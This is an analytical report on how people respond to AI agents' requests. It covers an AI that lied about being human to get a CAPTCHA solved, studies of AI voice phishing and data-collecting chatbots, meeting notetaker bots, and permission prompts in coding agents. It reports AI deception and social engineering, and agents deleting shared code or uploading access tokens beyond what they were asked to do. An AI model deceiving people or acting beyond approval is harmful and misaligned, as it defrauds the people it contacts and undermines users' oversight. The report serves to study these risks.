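It is less clear that the excuse made any difference. The worker had already solved one CAPTCHA for the model before asking the question, and answered the next one without mentioning the customer's eyesight. Money and reputation may have mattered more. The worker had finished the paid job and had just asked for a review when the model came back with its extra request. (It later left five stars and a 10% tip.)

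Agents can now process images, so they have less reason to ask a stranger for help with a picture puzzle. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports breaking reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA, at no cost and without training a model for the task. But an agent may still need a person for a password or a code sent to somebody's phone.

### Asking for secrets by telephone and chat

Four studies give a better idea of how often people say yes than the case of one TaskRabbit worker does. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to phone people and hold a conversation ("vishing" is phishing by voice). *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that collect personal details. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan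 and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with human partners over a week of texting. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) had people judge scam calls they had not received themselves.

| Study | Participants | Pretext | Went along | Comparison | Knew it was an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 people playing a company secretary | A colleague or business partner needs some information | 52% gave up a made-up secret | 77% without a warning, 33% with the strongest one; no human callers | Not told, but most said later that they had realised |
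| Zhan and colleagues | 502 chatbot users | A chatbot asks about the user while chatting | Over 90% gave personal details | 24% on a voluntary form | Yes, but not what it was for |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers | A new online friend recommends an app | 46% installed it | 18% for a human partner | No, they thought both partners were people |
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100 US adults | Five scams, including a relative in distress | 16.5% would or might comply | Human voices | They had to judge for themselves |

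Only Figueiredo and colleagues had an AI ask for a password. Each participant played a secretary at a fictional company and took three calls, one from a caller seeking confidential information. That caller got the chief executive's direct number from 49 of 80 people, the secretary's social security number from 40 of 80 and the secretary's login from 35 of 80 (44%). More people might have disclosed the login if the system hadn't tended to interrupt them as they spelled things out.

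These rates probably overstate what would happen in a real office, because the secrets were fictitious and nobody's job was at risk. However, one participant who worked for an IT company gave out the chief executive's direct number in the experiment, even though they wrote that their own employer never does this. The effect of the warnings is a little uncertain because the researchers recruited the four groups one after another rather than assigning people at random, but a fall from 77% to 33% is too large to be due to chance.

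Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 never actually refused. They offered to transfer the call or asked the caller to email the company, and the system hung up. Redirecting the caller is a polite way to say no, and it works because it moves the decision to someone who can check. Asked what had motivated them to share or withhold information, 35% of all participants chose "felt somewhat obliged or interested". That answer combines politeness with curiosity, so we can't tell how much either one mattered.

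Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned people to ordinary chatbots or to ones instructed to collect personal information. People mostly disclosed details such as their age, hobbies and country, though some disclosed their health conditions or income. Even details like these can help someone reset a password, as the Ghent robot's chat about first cars and birthplaces showed.

Politeness could explain some of the gap between over 90% in the chats and 24% on the form, since people can ignore a form, like Twente's phishing email, without snubbing anyone. But the form also asked for everything at once, before the chatbot had been of any use, and unlike a chatbot, it couldn't ask again.

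The friendliest chatbots offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. The paper's abstract calls this approach the most effective, but the blunter chatbots collected more details. People trusted the friendly ones more, though. They saw them as less of a privacy risk and were less likely to report giving them false answers. Among 40 people whose answers the researchers could show to be false, 33 had talked to one of the blunter kinds and four to a friendly one. Lying is another way to avoid an awkward refusal, and it protects people's information better than telling a friendly chatbot the truth.

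### Is a machine better at this than a person?

Gressel and colleagues' study is the only one of the four in which the same people dealt with both an AI and a human in live conversation. Volunteers texted both for a week, and on the last day each partner tried to get them to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, ten installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. The p-value for that difference could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps.

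The comparison wasn't quite fair either. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and they used different pretexts. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who texted as part of their job, and the AI seems to have put in more effort. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener. That suggests the AI's advantage came more from patience and attention, which a busy person finds hard to keep up for a week, than from skill at persuasion.

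Heiding and colleagues found that the best AI voices did about as well as human ones. The most successful scam used a cloned voice of a sister in distress, and 36% of listeners said they would or might comply. Messages about a bank card or an email account did much worse. Because the researchers counted "unsure" as compliance, and Bullee's survey showed how badly people predict their own behaviour, these figures are more useful for comparing scams than for estimating how many people would fall for one.

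The researchers think the main danger is that AI makes scam calls cheaper. They estimate that a human scammer on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the better AI voices would earn $1 to $3. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the same study, adds that a scammer would need at least 226 days of continuous calling to recover the cost of building the system. US wages are a poor benchmark, though, because large scam operations don't pay them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from these operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and heard that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. That will presumably change as the models get cheaper.

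### People whose job is to help

A resident who holds a door for a robot is doing a favour, while a company's IT help desk staff are doing their job when they get a caller back into an account, and refusing can look like bad service. Unlike the resident, they have real authority to grant access, but only to the account's owner, so security depends on checking who is calling. A security expert in IBM's *Scam (increasingly) likely* notes that many major breaches began with someone impersonating an employee and asking for a password reset.

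Clorox, the American maker of bleach, says attackers got into its network in 2023 by getting passwords from its help desk over the phone. It sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the lawsuit includes partial transcripts in which the caller says they can't connect because they have no password, and the agent offers to provide one without checking who they are. Clorox alleges that the attacker used this password and others from similar calls to paralyse its corporate network. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of services, which it had performed reasonably.

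If the transcripts are accurate, the agent skipped a check that might not have stopped the caller anyway. The Record reports that Clorox had told the desk to send employees to a self-service tool to verify themselves and reset their passwords. If the tool was down, the desk was to ask for the name of the employee's manager and the account's username. Both are weak credentials because an outsider can often find them. It would be better for the desk to ring the employee back on a number it already has. This is also easier to do politely, because the agent can apply the rule to everyone without accusing anyone of lying.

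Attackers also ask help desks to register a new device to receive an account's login codes. Kutscher, of the security firm Mandiant, says in Briefly's *Voice phishing skyrockets as smooth crims talk their way in* that a help desk "by default, tries to help". The Clorox transcripts are consistent with that, though a tired agent who handles dozens of resets a day might also skip the check out of habit.

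There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI caller getting a help desk to reset a password. *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* (McWalters, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI copy of an executive's voice fools a help desk. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of security chiefs said AI deepfakes had hit their organisations in the past year. An organisation can be targeted without giving in, and the caller may be a person using a cloned voice rather than software that runs the whole call.

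Criminals use software that runs the whole call, but the known examples target customers. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a criminal toolkit in which an AI plays a bank representative called Carolina. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) describes AI callers that pose as Apple support staff and ask owners of stolen devices for their passcodes and login codes. In both cases the AI poses as the helper. The people called probably act more out of worry about their money or phone, and trust in a familiar company, than out of kindness.

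The lack of a documented help-desk case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because companies rarely publish recordings of such calls and the employee who took one might not know that the caller was a machine. Figueiredo and colleagues' system obtained logins by posing as IT support, which suggests that the technology is good enough to deceive a help desk, at least against people playing a role. But human callers still succeed without it. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, reports that a hacker phoned a support worker at the Dutch telecoms company Odido, captured the worker's login with a fake web page and stole data on more than six million people. The Dutch police have released a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice, hoping that somebody will recognise it.

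### Saying "I am an AI"

When the TaskRabbit worker asked the model what it was, it lied. None of the four studies can directly show whether the truth would have led to a refusal, because none of them randomly varied whether the AI identified itself.

In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which either human staff or a voice chatbot made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The chatbot sold as much as proficient staff when it didn't say that it was a machine, but saying so at the start of the call cut its sales by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. This looks like good evidence that disclosure removes some of the pressure to be polite.

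But people also gave a lot away to machines they had recognised. When Figueiredo and colleagues told participants after the calls that the callers had been AIs, 82% said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Only 43 people did not say this, so at least 81 of the 124 who gave up a secret did. Some may have been claiming this with hindsight, and others may have realised only after the call in which they gave up the secret. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of them thought they were helping a person. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, participants knew from the start that they were talking to a chatbot, and over 90% of those who met a data-seeking version still gave it personal details.

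The simplest explanation for the different results is that Luo's customers could hang up, while participants in the other two experiments had agreed to take part for money and so had a reason to keep talking to the machine. The type of request may also matter. Customers don't owe anyone a purchase, but a secretary who believes that the IT department has sent an automated caller may see no reason to treat it differently from a human colleague. In that case the secretary is trusting the company, and learning that the caller is an AI doesn't weaken that trust.

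Heiding and colleagues also found that how persuasive a caller seemed predicted people's willingness to comply better than how human it sounded, whether or not they thought it was an AI. People correctly identified about 70% of the AI voices but only 24–46% of the human ones, so they seem to have been suspicious of every caller. Those who often used AI were no better at spotting it.

If disclosing that an agent is an AI makes people less polite to it but no less trusting, disclosure should do more to stop an agent that asks for a favour than one that claims to be from IT. The agent also couldn't use the vision-impairment excuse. To compare the effect on the two kinds of request, researchers could have the same AI caller make both to people who are free to hang up, and identify itself as an AI in half of the calls.

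The law requires disclosure in some situations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's narrower law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It doesn't cover a phone call asking for a password, though fraud laws may well apply. The QUIET Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would require robocalls that use AI to imitate a person to disclose this at the start. AARP, which represents older Americans, endorsed the House and Senate versions in 2025 and found large majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents in favour.

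Criminals will ignore disclosure rules, and an AI model's own safeguards may not make up for that. Gressel and colleagues needed only one sentence of instruction to get commercial models to hide that they were AIs. The rules are more useful with honest agents, but they only reveal that the caller is an AI. Suppose an employee who is locked out of an account asks an AI assistant to phone the help desk, and the assistant truthfully says that it is an AI calling for the employee. The help desk still doesn't know whether the employee sent it, or whether the company lets employees use software to collect their passwords.

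## Meeting assistants admitted from the waiting room

An AI notetaker is software that records an online meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary. Many notetakers attend as a bot that appears in the list of participants. Unlike an AI assistant phoning a help desk, the bot usually joins under the name of the person who sent it. It is the closest software equivalent to the robot at the dormitory door, because it often has to wait in a lobby until somebody inside clicks "Admit".

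Suppose Sam uses one of these services and has accepted an invitation to someone else's meeting. The bot gets in as follows:

1. Sam signs up for the service and links a calendar to it.
2. The service finds the invitation in the calendar and sends a bot when the meeting starts.
3. The bot appears in the waiting room under a name such as "Sam's notetaker".
4. The host admits it, perhaps along with everyone else who is waiting.
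5. The bot records the conversation, and the service produces a transcript.

Other participants may have to sign up to read the transcript, according to *How do I protect my Zoom sessions from AI Bots?*, a help page from the University of Illinois Chicago. If they also link their calendars, the bots spread to more meetings.

Sam may not know that the bot is coming. Carleton College's *An Uninvited Guest* warns that an old calendar link can keep sending an Otter.ai bot to meetings long after the user has stopped using the service. A host who admits the bot as a courtesy to Sam may be admitting one that Sam didn't mean to send.

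A bot can seem legitimate because it carries the name of someone the host invited. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to Effectively Manage AI Meeting Assistants* tells hosts to look out for names like "Matt's Otter.ai Bot". If the host invited Matt, turning away his bot can feel like a snub to him. Even so, turning away a bot is easier than shutting a door on a robot, because the host can leave the bot in the waiting room without saying anything. Objecting is probably harder for the other participants, who have to interrupt a meeting that has already started.

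### Who can consent for the room?

A host can usually decide who attends a meeting, but not always whether someone may record it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains that some American states allow recording if one participant consents, while others require everyone's consent. In those stricter states, no one, including the host, can consent for the other participants.

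The other conditions for sanctioned access can also go unmet. A host who admits "Sam's notetaker" probably thinks of it as Sam's tool, but the audio may go to the company that runs it. The host may also have agreed to a summary for Sam but not to the company training its own AI on the conversation.

Some of the worst embarrassment has come from assistants that kept recording after a meeting ended. A deal between the engineer Alex Bilzerian and a venture capital firm fell through after Otter emailed him a transcript of their Zoom call in September 2024. The transcript included several hours of conversation from after the call, in which the investors discussed what Bilzerian described as "strategic failures and cooked metrics", according to UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026).

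Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a similar case. An engineering company dismissed Lindsay Waninger during a remote meeting that the notetaker Fireflies was transcribing. Waninger left, the others kept talking, and Fireflies later gave Waninger the whole transcript, in which one colleague said of a possible replacement, "Hopefully a relatively strapping young man." Waninger is now suing for discrimination. The colleagues would hardly have talked this way with Waninger on the call, but they apparently forgot that the bot was still transcribing.

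Some designers treat staying in a meeting with a visible bot as consent. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that speaks in meetings, takes this view. The agent appears under its own name and can raise a hand before speaking, so the group can decide whether to hear it. Inferring consent from staying seems reasonable for colleagues who know what the agent does and can easily leave. It is less convincing for an employee whose manager called the meeting, or for someone who was already talking when the bot joined.

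Courts also sometimes infer consent from behaviour. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 California case in which the plaintiff lost partly because of implied consent to call recording. But someone can accept a recording without accepting every use of it. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a customer who phoned a restaurant and heard that the call would be recorded. The customer is suing the AI company that answered, arguing that the notice didn't reveal that the company would keep the conversation to improve its models.

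### Why people let it stay

Nobody appears to have measured how much politeness contributes to hosts admitting notetakers or participants tolerating them. Surveys show that people often don't get a clear chance to refuse. In July 2026, a law firm commissioned a survey of 500 employed Americans, of whom 167 had been in a work meeting with a notetaker. Only 34.7% of those 167 said someone always asked their permission first, according to the software vendor WorkClaw. In the full sample, 22.4% didn't know whether a notetaker had ever recorded them.

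Many people also don't know that they may have a right to object, so they may stay quiet for that reason rather than out of politeness. In the same survey, 41.8% didn't know that recording laws applied to work meetings, and 11.6% thought one participant's consent was enough everywhere, according to the broadcaster KEYT.

Others may not mind. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study in automotive engineering, asked 41 people whether they would agree to recording for automatic minutes. Their answers averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). However, the question included a promise that the recording would be deleted after processing and used for nothing else, which a participant can't assume about Sam's bot. When asked for reasons against recording, 12 people mentioned confidential or personal data, and four were simply uncomfortable with it.

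Software Finder's *AI Note Taking Tools* reports that 15% of workers feel uncomfortable in meetings where AI takes notes. At that rate, a meeting of eight randomly chosen workers has a 73% chance of including at least one who feels uncomfortable, so a lack of objections doesn't show that everyone is happy with the AI.

The best evidence of awkwardness is about asking for consent rather than refusing it. In *All of the White People Went First* (2022), an interview study of video meetings at work, people reported that hosts rarely asked before recording. One participant's experience suggested that asking was "awkward" because the software offered few ways to do it. Some people also felt more self-conscious in recorded meetings and switched to typing in the chat. They may have been uncomfortable without telling the host.

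The Ethics Centre's *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?* also says that asking can feel awkward, and suggests telling people that the alternative is to take notes by hand. This is a good way to ask because someone who says no isn't leaving the group without notes, but they still have to say no in front of everyone. UNC Charlotte's *How do I prevent AI bots such as Otter.ai and Read.ai* has the same weakness. It tells hosts not to use a bot if attendees are uncomfortable, but hosts first have to find out whether anyone is.

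Another possible explanation is that people have become so used to notetakers that they no longer question them. Windows Central's *Do you know everyone in your meeting?* gives this explanation, but it is one journalist's impression.

Some people do refuse notetakers. Corporate lawyers have begun removing them before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Lawyers have more at stake than most participants. One attorney warns in Bussewitz (2026), *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, that a client could lose the right to keep a conversation confidential if it is shared with a notetaking company. This risk also gives lawyers a way to refuse without insulting Sam.

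To test whether awkwardness keeps everyone else quiet, researchers could let half of the participants object to the assistant privately before the meeting, as with the resident who decides by phone, and ask the other half to object during it. Running the test among people of equal rank would help rule out fear of the boss as the reason for their silence.

### The lawsuit against Otter.ai

Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 where another participant used Otter's notetaker. Brewer sued that August. The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025) alleges that the bot asks the host for permission only if the host isn't an Otter user, and never asks the other participants. If the host has linked a meeting account to Otter, the bot can allegedly join without anyone in the meeting approving it. Otter can email participants before a meeting,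 but this setting is allegedly off by default.

Brewer also objects to Otter using recordings and transcripts to train its speech recognition. The complaint doesn't clearly state whether Brewer noticed the bot during the call. It alleges that Brewer had no reason to suspect that Otter, "as opposed to the Otter accountholder", would obtain the conversation. Even a participant who sees the bot's name may not realise that Otter itself will obtain the conversation.

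Otter told Gizmodo that only a user can start a recording and that its terms make users responsible for getting permission (*Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*). In court, it argued that it merely provides a service for the account holder or host and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026).

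Making users responsible is somewhat reasonable because Sam chose the tool and knows who will be in the meeting. But Sam may have forgotten about the calendar link, and would struggle to explain how the company uses the data. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) recommends that companies either get consent themselves or make the product unusable without it.

A federal court combined Brewer's suit with three others. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims go ahead. The table is based on O'Connell, *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

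| Claim | Ruling on Otter's request to dismiss |
|---|---|
| Federal wiretapping law | Goes ahead |
| California wiretapping law | The core claim goes ahead |
| Illinois law on biometric data, over voiceprints | Goes ahead |
| Federal and state laws on unauthorised computer access | Dismissed because the plaintiffs had not alleged the necessary kind of loss |
| Invasion of privacy | Goes ahead only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

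At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could amount to a violation of the law. Lee found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because it allegedly kept conversations and used them for its own purposes. Federal law normally allows recording with one participant's consent, unless the recording serves a wrongful purpose. Lee found it plausible that Otter's recording did.

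Otter can still contest the facts, and most of the dismissals allow the plaintiffs to file a revised complaint. Some accounts overstate the ruling, such as Clifford Chance's report that the court held that Otter "was a third-party eavesdropper", which would settle one of the main disputes in the case. A week after the ruling, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) described the case as "still in its infancy". No ruling on whether Otter broke the law appears to have followed.

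### Labels in the lobby

In March 2026, Microsoft announced that Teams would detect notetaking bots from outside the organisation hosting a meeting. It planned to finish the rollout in June but later postponed this to October, according to Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* (2026). Under the default setting described in Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*, Teams sends a detected bot to the lobby even if the meeting normally lets everyone straight in, and reminds the organiser of the risks before they admit it.

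This should help with hosts who admit everyone out of habit. It also makes refusing less personal, because the host can blame the software. However, presenters can admit bots too unless the organisation changes a setting, so Microsoft recommends leaving the decision to organisers and co-organisers.

Teams groups detected bots under "Suspected threats", according to Microsoft's announcement. If most of them are colleagues' ordinary notetakers, hosts may learn to ignore the label. Microsoft is also testing a way for bot makers to register their products, which would then appear under "Waiting" with the people. Registration can help a host tell a known product from an unknown one, but it doesn't show that anyone in the meeting has agreed to a recording.

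Microsoft acknowledges that Teams' bot detection may miss some bots and occasionally flag people as bots. A host can correct the label, but only after the guest has been waiting among the suspected threats. Zoom's list of known bots may also be incomplete, according to a reply in *Stopping users with Otter.ai from joining meeting*, a discussion on Zoom's user forum.

Zoom and Google also offer their own notetakers, which a host or co-host has to start. Zoom's version asks individual participants to agree, according to UC Today's *Microsoft, Zoom and Google Tighten Meeting Bot Controls* (2026). This comes closer to asking everyone in the meeting than admitting a bot from the lobby does, though participants may still feel pressure to click yes. The platforms also have a commercial interest in restricting outside bots, which compete with their own notetakers.

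An organisation can also decide for its hosts, so that a lecturer, for example, doesn't have to judge whether keeping out a student's notetaker would be rude. MSU IT's *Security improvements for AI collaboration tool* (2026) announced that Michigan State University would block outside bots from connecting directly to Zoom and Teams, while offering alternatives it supports.

### Recording without a bot

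Blocking bots does not stop software that records on a participant's own computer. Granola, a notetaking app, captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears in the waiting room. A lawsuit filed in California in July 2026 alleges that Granola intercepts conversations without consent and that its website advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there" (Holland & Knight, 2026). Granola can post a notice in the meeting chat or add a watermark to the user's video, but Bleicher and Landis report that the user allegedly has to switch these features on.

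Clifford Chance also warns employers about recorders built into tie clips, smart glasses and cards the size of a credit card. These don't rely on politeness, because nobody asks the host to admit them. Stricter waiting-room rules could make them more attractive, since a user whose bot is often left in the waiting room can switch to a recorder that doesn't need to be admitted.

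## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Before it acts, it shows a permission prompt and waits for a click. A meeting host might have to decide about one or two notetakers a day, but a programmer using a coding agent can face dozens or even hundreds of these prompts. Programmers approve almost all of them, even though there is no robot at the door and no colleague on the call to disappoint.

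### What a yes allows

The best-documented example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It can read and search files without asking. In manual mode, it asks before changing a file or running a command, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to get an old project working, and the agent asks to run "python3 setup.py". The prompt shows only that short command, but approving it runs all the code in setup.py, which may be hundreds of lines long and which the programmer may never have opened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command as an example of a prompt that looks routine but can authorise any code.

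Unless the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, the script usually runs with the programmer's own access, so it can delete files, read saved passwords and use them to reach other systems. Anthropic has logged mistakes by agents inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of some code from a shared server. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic blames overeagerness to finish the job, not an attack.

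*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (a few involved both). People mostly write such reports when something has gone badly wrong, so the reports can't show how often approval leads to harm.

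### Approval rates and standing permissions

Anthropic reported in its first account of 2026 that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%.

People can approve most prompts and still review them carefully. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a programmer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.5% of commands, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people are paying less attention, or that agents proposed fewer bad commands as the models improved. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

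Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see, either by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that approves a whole class of commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run by an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

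The 5% and 43% may be shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unrestricted permission, and in the second, about half did. Either way, 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips all prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

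A permission rule that a programmer writes to run one Python test still applies next month, and it may permit things the programmer would refuse if asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about the agents they use, and 23.4% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they would never let an agent delete files. But if any of them has a rule that allows all Python programs, an agent can delete files through Python without asking.

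Permissions can also be hard to take back. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents. They found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but reopening an old session restored it.

Browser makers face a similar choice when someone ignores a security warning. The browser can ask again next time or remember the decision. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt found four different policies among eight major browsers. Asking every time annoys people who believe the warning is a false alarm, but never asking again can turn one hasty click into a permanent permission.

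### One dangerous command

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

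Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of an automatic check, in which a separate AI model decides whether to block an action. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
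| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. With a sample this large, chance can't explain the difference.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a backup to the check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%. If people and the check made mistakes independently, we would expect the testers to have caught about 16. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too. Having both review every command would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the check alone, an improvement of less than one percentage point. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

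Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate didn't change. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would tiredness. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

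The 17% is more surprising than the decline, because roughly five out of six testers approved a dangerous command even near the beginning of the session. A long run of prompts therefore can't explain most of the failures. But habituation can start very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. The testers had probably also clicked through thousands of other dialogs before the session.

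Some testers may not have understood the command. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption calls them "paid developers". A professional tester doesn't necessarily know what a shell command does.

The biggest limitation is that nobody was working on their own project, so a mistaken approval couldn't harm anything the testers cared about. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 36% of people who used their own bank passwords clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, many of whom were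 playing a role with fake passwords. Programmers would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work, though it is hard to know how many more.

Anthropic also commissioned the study of its own feature and used the result to justify turning the check on by default for several of its plans from 14 August 2026. It doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. (In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.)

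Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the check. But users chose which mode to use, so other differences between the sessions may explain some of the gap.

Willison is convinced that the check is better than constantly asking people, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. That seems right. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that routine prompts protect people well, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands.

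### Is this courtesy?

Claude Code sometimes asks the user to approve a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. If people generally went along with the agent out of politeness, we would expect them to accept its plans too. Rejecting a plan seems ruder than denying a single permission, since it turns down the agent's whole approach.

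Habituation explains the difference better. Plans appear less often than prompts, and each is different, so people are less likely to start ignoring them. But plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while plans give much more information. A programmer may reject a harmless plan because it would take too long or use the wrong tool. So the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much less attention people pay to prompts.

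People may also approve a command because they have already approved the plan behind it. Experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). This saves time but depends on the agent following the plan. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only those on the user's own computer, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Someone who had approved the cleanup could easily approve that command too.

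*Trained to accept?* (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. People were less likely to agree when the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary, and more likely to agree the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. The researchers concluded that people had learned to accept licence agreements blindly, and that this habit outweighed a small positive effect of politeness. If the same is true of coding agents, adding "please" to a permission prompt could make people read it more carefully, because it would look less like the prompts they are used to.

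Salerno and colleagues' interviews suggest that people also approve prompts to save time. One practitioner said that reading each request and deciding whether to approve it was "exhausting". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using a faster tool. Nobody in the study appears to have worried about offending the agent. Some of the approvals may reflect overtrust, since 57% of survey participants were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, but that trust may be reasonable if the agent is reliable.

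*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about why they had heeded or ignored real warnings. A coding agent could separate these reasons in a similar way, by occasionally asking a user, right after an approval, what the command does and why they approved it. People who can't describe the command probably didn't read it. Those who can describe it, but approved it because they expected the agent to know best, were relying on trust. The agent would have to ask rarely, or people would start clicking through the question too.

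### What browser warnings show

People can become habituated to warnings and still heed some of them. Akhawe and Felt measured how often people continued to a website despite a browser warning, using more than 25 million warnings from May and June 2013.

| Warning | People who continued |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware or phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome, phishing | 18% |
| Chrome, malware | 23% |
| Firefox, insecure connection | 33% |
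| Chrome, insecure connection | 70% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while many of the connection warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites. People seem to have learned the difference. Permission prompts are more like the connection warnings, since nearly all of them are for harmless commands.

People clicked past Chrome's connection warning much more often than Firefox's. False alarms can't explain the difference, since both browsers warned about the same problem. Firefox remembered by default when someone had accepted a website's certificate (its proof of identity), while Chrome asked again each time, which may have taught Chrome users to ignore the warning. But the two warnings also looked different, and Firefox's took three clicks to get past instead of one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition.

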